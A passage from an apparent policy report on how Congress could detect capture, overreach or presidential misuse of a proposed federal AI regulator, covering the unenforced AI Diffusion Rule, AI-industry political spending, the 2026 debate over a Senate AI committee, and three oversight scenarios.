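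Growing coverage is the most ambiguous sign of capture or drift, because a faithful regulator should also cover more developers if small ones start to build dangerous models. A regulator expanding for that reason should be able to show that the newly covered models present the danger named in the statute.

Congress would probably hear about overreach sooner than about capture, because overreach costs companies money, and they have lawyers and lobbyists. When a regulator is too lenient, the companies have no reason to complain, and the people at risk may not know that a model exists.

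### A rule that stayed on the books

The Commerce Department, which would house the regulator that the FRONTIER Act proposes, stopped enforcing its AI Diffusion Rule in 2025 without repealing it. The department had published the rule on 15 January, in the last week of the Biden administration. The rule required licences to export advanced AI chips and the weights of the most advanced models. Companies had to comply with most of it by 15 May.

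On 13 May, under President Trump, the department announced in a press release that it had told its officials not to enforce the rule, which it called "ill-conceived and counterproductive". It also promised to repeal and replace the rule. The department described the repeal as "announced" in one version of the release and "initiated" in another. A year later it had taken none of the formal steps for repeal, such as publishing a proposal for comment, and the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations.

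GAO (2026) considered whether the press release was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act. If it was, the department should have sent it to Congress before it took effect, and members could have tried to cancel it by joint resolution. The department argued that it had only begun the repeal process, and that the rest of the announcement was a choice about how to use its enforcement staff.

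GAO agreed that the planned repeal was not final, so Congress could not review it yet. But it found that the order to stop enforcement was final, because the order was not part of any process that might change it. The order applied to every exporter and in practice suspended the rule's licensing and reporting duties. GAO distinguished this from a decision about when to enforce, such as the Education Department's decision to give student borrowers a year's relief from the usual penalties for missed payments. Those borrowers still owed the money, and interest kept accruing.

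The decision came on 12 May 2026, a day short of a year after the announcement. The department did not give GAO its views until January. Even then, the remedy was weak, because the president could veto a resolution canceling his own administration's policy.

A limitation rider would not have helped much either, because a rider blocks spending, and declining to enforce a rule requires almost none. Congress could have barred the department from spending money on the formal repeal, but that would have left the rule in place but unenforced. Members who wanted the rule enforced would have needed a statute that let someone other than the department enforce it.

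It is unclear whether this was capture. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had publicly attacked the rule, and the department's policy moved in the direction Nvidia wanted, but the new president's preference for lighter regulation is enough to explain the change. The public interest is also in dispute. Supporters of the rule wanted to keep powerful technology from rival states, while opponents thought it would send foreign buyers to Chinese suppliers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the president broad authority to control exports and doesn't settle that dispute, so it is hard to say that either administration departed from Congress's intentions. The evidence does show that a regulator can stop enforcing an AI rule overnight, without asking for comments, and leave the text in place.

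Hendrix and Jackson (2026), in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*, record a more direct accusation. In November 2026, after Nvidia reinstated its chief executive, Jensen Huang, the House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries promised to investigate what he called "corrupt abuse of power" by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the department. This is an allegation by a political opponent, but subpoenas could produce emails and meeting records, the evidence of intent and action that outsiders usually lack.

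### Who watches Congress?

An industry can also get what it wants from Congress, as real estate agents did with their clause in the spending acts. Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture covers laws as well as how agencies apply them, so an investigator can apply the same three-part test to a rider.

AI companies and their investors now spend heavily on elections. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a political group that started with more than $100 million. Its first target, chosen that November, was Alex Bores, a candidate for the House who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act. By comparison, the fund that industry raised to fight the Federal Trade Commission's plan on children's advertising was worth about $80 million in today's money.

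The money doesn't all go to one side. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safety rules. Competition between donors makes it less likely that one view will win everywhere, but both sides' money comes from companies and investors with a stake in the result. This kind of spending can be evidence that an industry tried to shape the law. An investigator would still have to show that it moved the law away from the public interest.

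Members of Congress also have personal and professional ties to the industry. *The Democrats' New AI Panel Is Led by Big Tech Allies* (Shaw and Moore, 2025) reports that Josh Gottheimer, a co-chair of the House Democrats' AI commission, held as much as tens of millions of dollars of stock in large technology companies. Just Security's *U.S. Senate AI Hearings Highlight Increased Need for Regulation* reports that many observers complained that technology executives dominated the guest list for the Senate's AI Insight Forum.

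Early access to drafts can also be a sign of capture. In 2026 Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were working on a bill about catastrophic risks from AI. Semafor reported that leading AI companies and advocacy groups were giving Senate staff feedback on the text before the public could read it. The advocacy groups' involvement makes this look less like capture, but smaller developers and independent researchers may have had no chance to respond.

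Riders often pass with little notice, so Congress could require the sponsor of any rider on an AI regulator to name the companies that asked for it. This would give other members a reason to read the rider, though it would not prevent the rider from passing.

### The dispute over a Senate AI committee

Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections and will take control on 3 January 2027. They agreed that Congress should watch AI more closely but disagreed about who should do it. Responsibility is already spread across several committees. The Future of Life Institute's *The Staffer's Guide to Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026) lists, among others, the Senate Banking Committee, which handles export controls, and a House Judiciary subcommittee with artificial intelligence in its name.

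Some senators had asked for a new committee before the election. In September, Ben Ray Luján called for a bipartisan select committee on AI (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). Ruben Gallego asked the leaders of both parties to start one with the new Congress, after a former Anthropic researcher warned of a rush to build AI that can improve itself (Office of Senator Gallego, *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*).

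The question then became part of a contest between Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen to lead the Senate's Democrats. On 19 November Senator John Hickenlooper wrote to both of them, suggesting a select committee that would work alongside the existing committees and have enough power and resources to keep up with the technology (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). The next day the Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026) reported that the party was still debating how to set guardrails quickly.

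Van Hollen replied with a different plan. He wanted a bipartisan joint committee, a larger role for the committees that already oversee AI, and compulsory independent evaluation of the leading AI companies (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*). House Democrats were separately preparing a select committee with subpoena power, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

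Either kind of committee could help Congress spot capture if it had engineers on its staff and could demand the regulator's test results. But it would also add another overseer, and the survey by Clinton, Lewis and Selin suggests that extra overseers may help the White House more than Congress. A committee that could only investigate would still need the Commerce committees to change the law and the appropriations committees to change the budget.

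Congress could give one committee all of this work, but that also has a drawback, because companies would know exactly whom to lobby. From 1946 to 1977, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had unusually complete control of nuclear legislation. Its members became experts, and critics came to see the committee as a promoter of the industry it oversaw.

Hickenlooper's letter also presented the committee as a way of "positioning Democrats as the party Americans trust". Republicans might dismiss the findings of a committee with that aim, even if they were accurate, and Congress would need Republican votes to override a veto.

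### Scenario one: a captured regulator that does too little

Suppose Congress has passed the July version of the FRONTIER Act. The Under Secretary misses the deadline for licensing auditors, then licenses two auditors whose methods come from the developers. The office raises the compute threshold tenfold, citing a study that developers paid for, and it never seeks a penalty.

Congress would see the late rules and the higher threshold, but it probably would not notice that the tests were weak, since the models would keep passing them. Companies would be content, so they would not make their usual complaints. The first clear warning might come from a whistleblower, an outside tester or an accident.

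A statutory hammer, a default rule that takes effect if the regulator misses its deadline, is the best tool against the delay. To address the weak tests, Congress would need to set a minimum standard that a court could apply and let states or members of the public sue. Assigning auditors at random would reduce developers' influence over them. Adding these measures later would require a new statute, so they would work much better if Congress put them in the original one.

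A rider would make this regulator worse, because a rider can only stop work, and the office is already reluctant to do that work. A punitive budget cut would also make it worse, because the office would depend even more on the developers' figures. Adding plain deadlines would do little, because the office already ignores the ones it has.

### Scenario two: a regulator that overreaches

Suppose the Under Secretary publishes guidance asking every developer to wait 90 days before releasing an updated model. The statute contains no such waiting period, but officials hint that a company that refuses will have trouble with its auditor's licence.

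Congress would hear about this within days. Developers would send members the guidance, along with their own legal arguments and cost estimates. Members would still need advice from someone other than the developers, because a company could describe an ordinary safety rule in the same alarmed language.

Courts could act without Congress. Since *Loper Bright*, judges no longer have to accept the regulator's reading of its statute, and a developer harmed by the guidance could sue. The regulator might respond that guidance binds nobody, so the threats would matter as evidence that the guidance is binding in practice. A limitation rider would also suit this problem because it could bar the office from spending money to enforce the waiting period without stopping its other work.

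The rider would need careful wording, because a vague one could scare staff away from legitimate work, as the clause on gun research did. Staff might stop testing updated models altogether for fear that someone would call it enforcement.

A hammer with a strict default would make this scenario worse, because the regulator could get its waiting period by missing a deadline. A general budget cut would also be a poor remedy, because the Under Secretary could cut the incident reporting line instead.

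### Scenario three: a regulator that the president redirects

In 2026 the executive branch treated individual AI companies in ways that alarmed members of Congress. After Anthropic and the Defense Department disagreed about how the military could use Anthropic's systems, the administration designated the company a supply chain risk. Senator Warner's office called the designation unprecedented in *Warner Leads Colleagues in Pressing for Answers on AI Companies' Engagements* (2026). In August five senators complained that the administration's oversight of new models was unpredictable and its standards for judging their risk were opaque, according to *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), also from Warner's office.

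A president could use a statutory regulator in the same way. Suppose two companies release models with similar dangers. One has refused a military contract, and the other's owner is a donor. The president tells the Commerce Secretary to suspend the first company's model and leave the second's alone. The secretary writes careful, true findings about the first company's model.

Congress would receive a copy of the suspension order, and nothing in it would look wrong. The evidence of abuse would come from comparing the suspended model with the second one, for which no order or findings exist. Members might struggle to get the test results. In October 2026, Democrats were still pressing the White House over an AI framework it had not made public (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*).

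Career officials are one safeguard against misuse, because they run the tests and draft the findings, and they may object or talk to Congress. Peterson points out that this protection could weaken if agencies hand their reviews to language models. An executive who wants to misuse an agency now has to persuade many officials to apply the rules selectively, but if the review were automated, a few insiders could revise a submission until it passed.

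Required findings, short time limits and court review would help the company the president had targeted. It could ask a judge why the secretary had suspended its model and spared a similar one. Nobody could easily challenge the decision to spare the donor's model, because people at risk from that model would struggle to show a particular injury. Congress could reduce this problem by requiring the secretary to report every decision not to act on an auditor's warning to members of both parties on the relevant committees, and to include the test results.

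A rider could forbid spending on a suspension order that lacked such a report. If the secretary ignored the rider, the targeted company could raise the violation in court, but the president's own Justice Department probably wouldn't prosecute anyone.

Broader emergency powers would make this problem worse, even if Congress granted them to deal with a regulator that did too little. A statutory default (a "hammer") that only the attorney general could enforce would also make it worse, because the president could promise not to enforce it against companies that cooperated, much as Trump suspended enforcement of the TikTok ban. A budget cut would remove career staff and leave the political appointees in place.

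This would also be the hardest of the three for Congress to correct by law, because the president who gave the orders could veto the bill. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, makes the same point about any AI bill the new majority sends to Trump. The Democrats' Senate majority falls well short of the two thirds needed to override a veto, since Hickenlooper expected them to hold at most 56 seats. They could instead attach a reporting duty to a spending bill the president needed, or use subpoenas to get the test results for both models.
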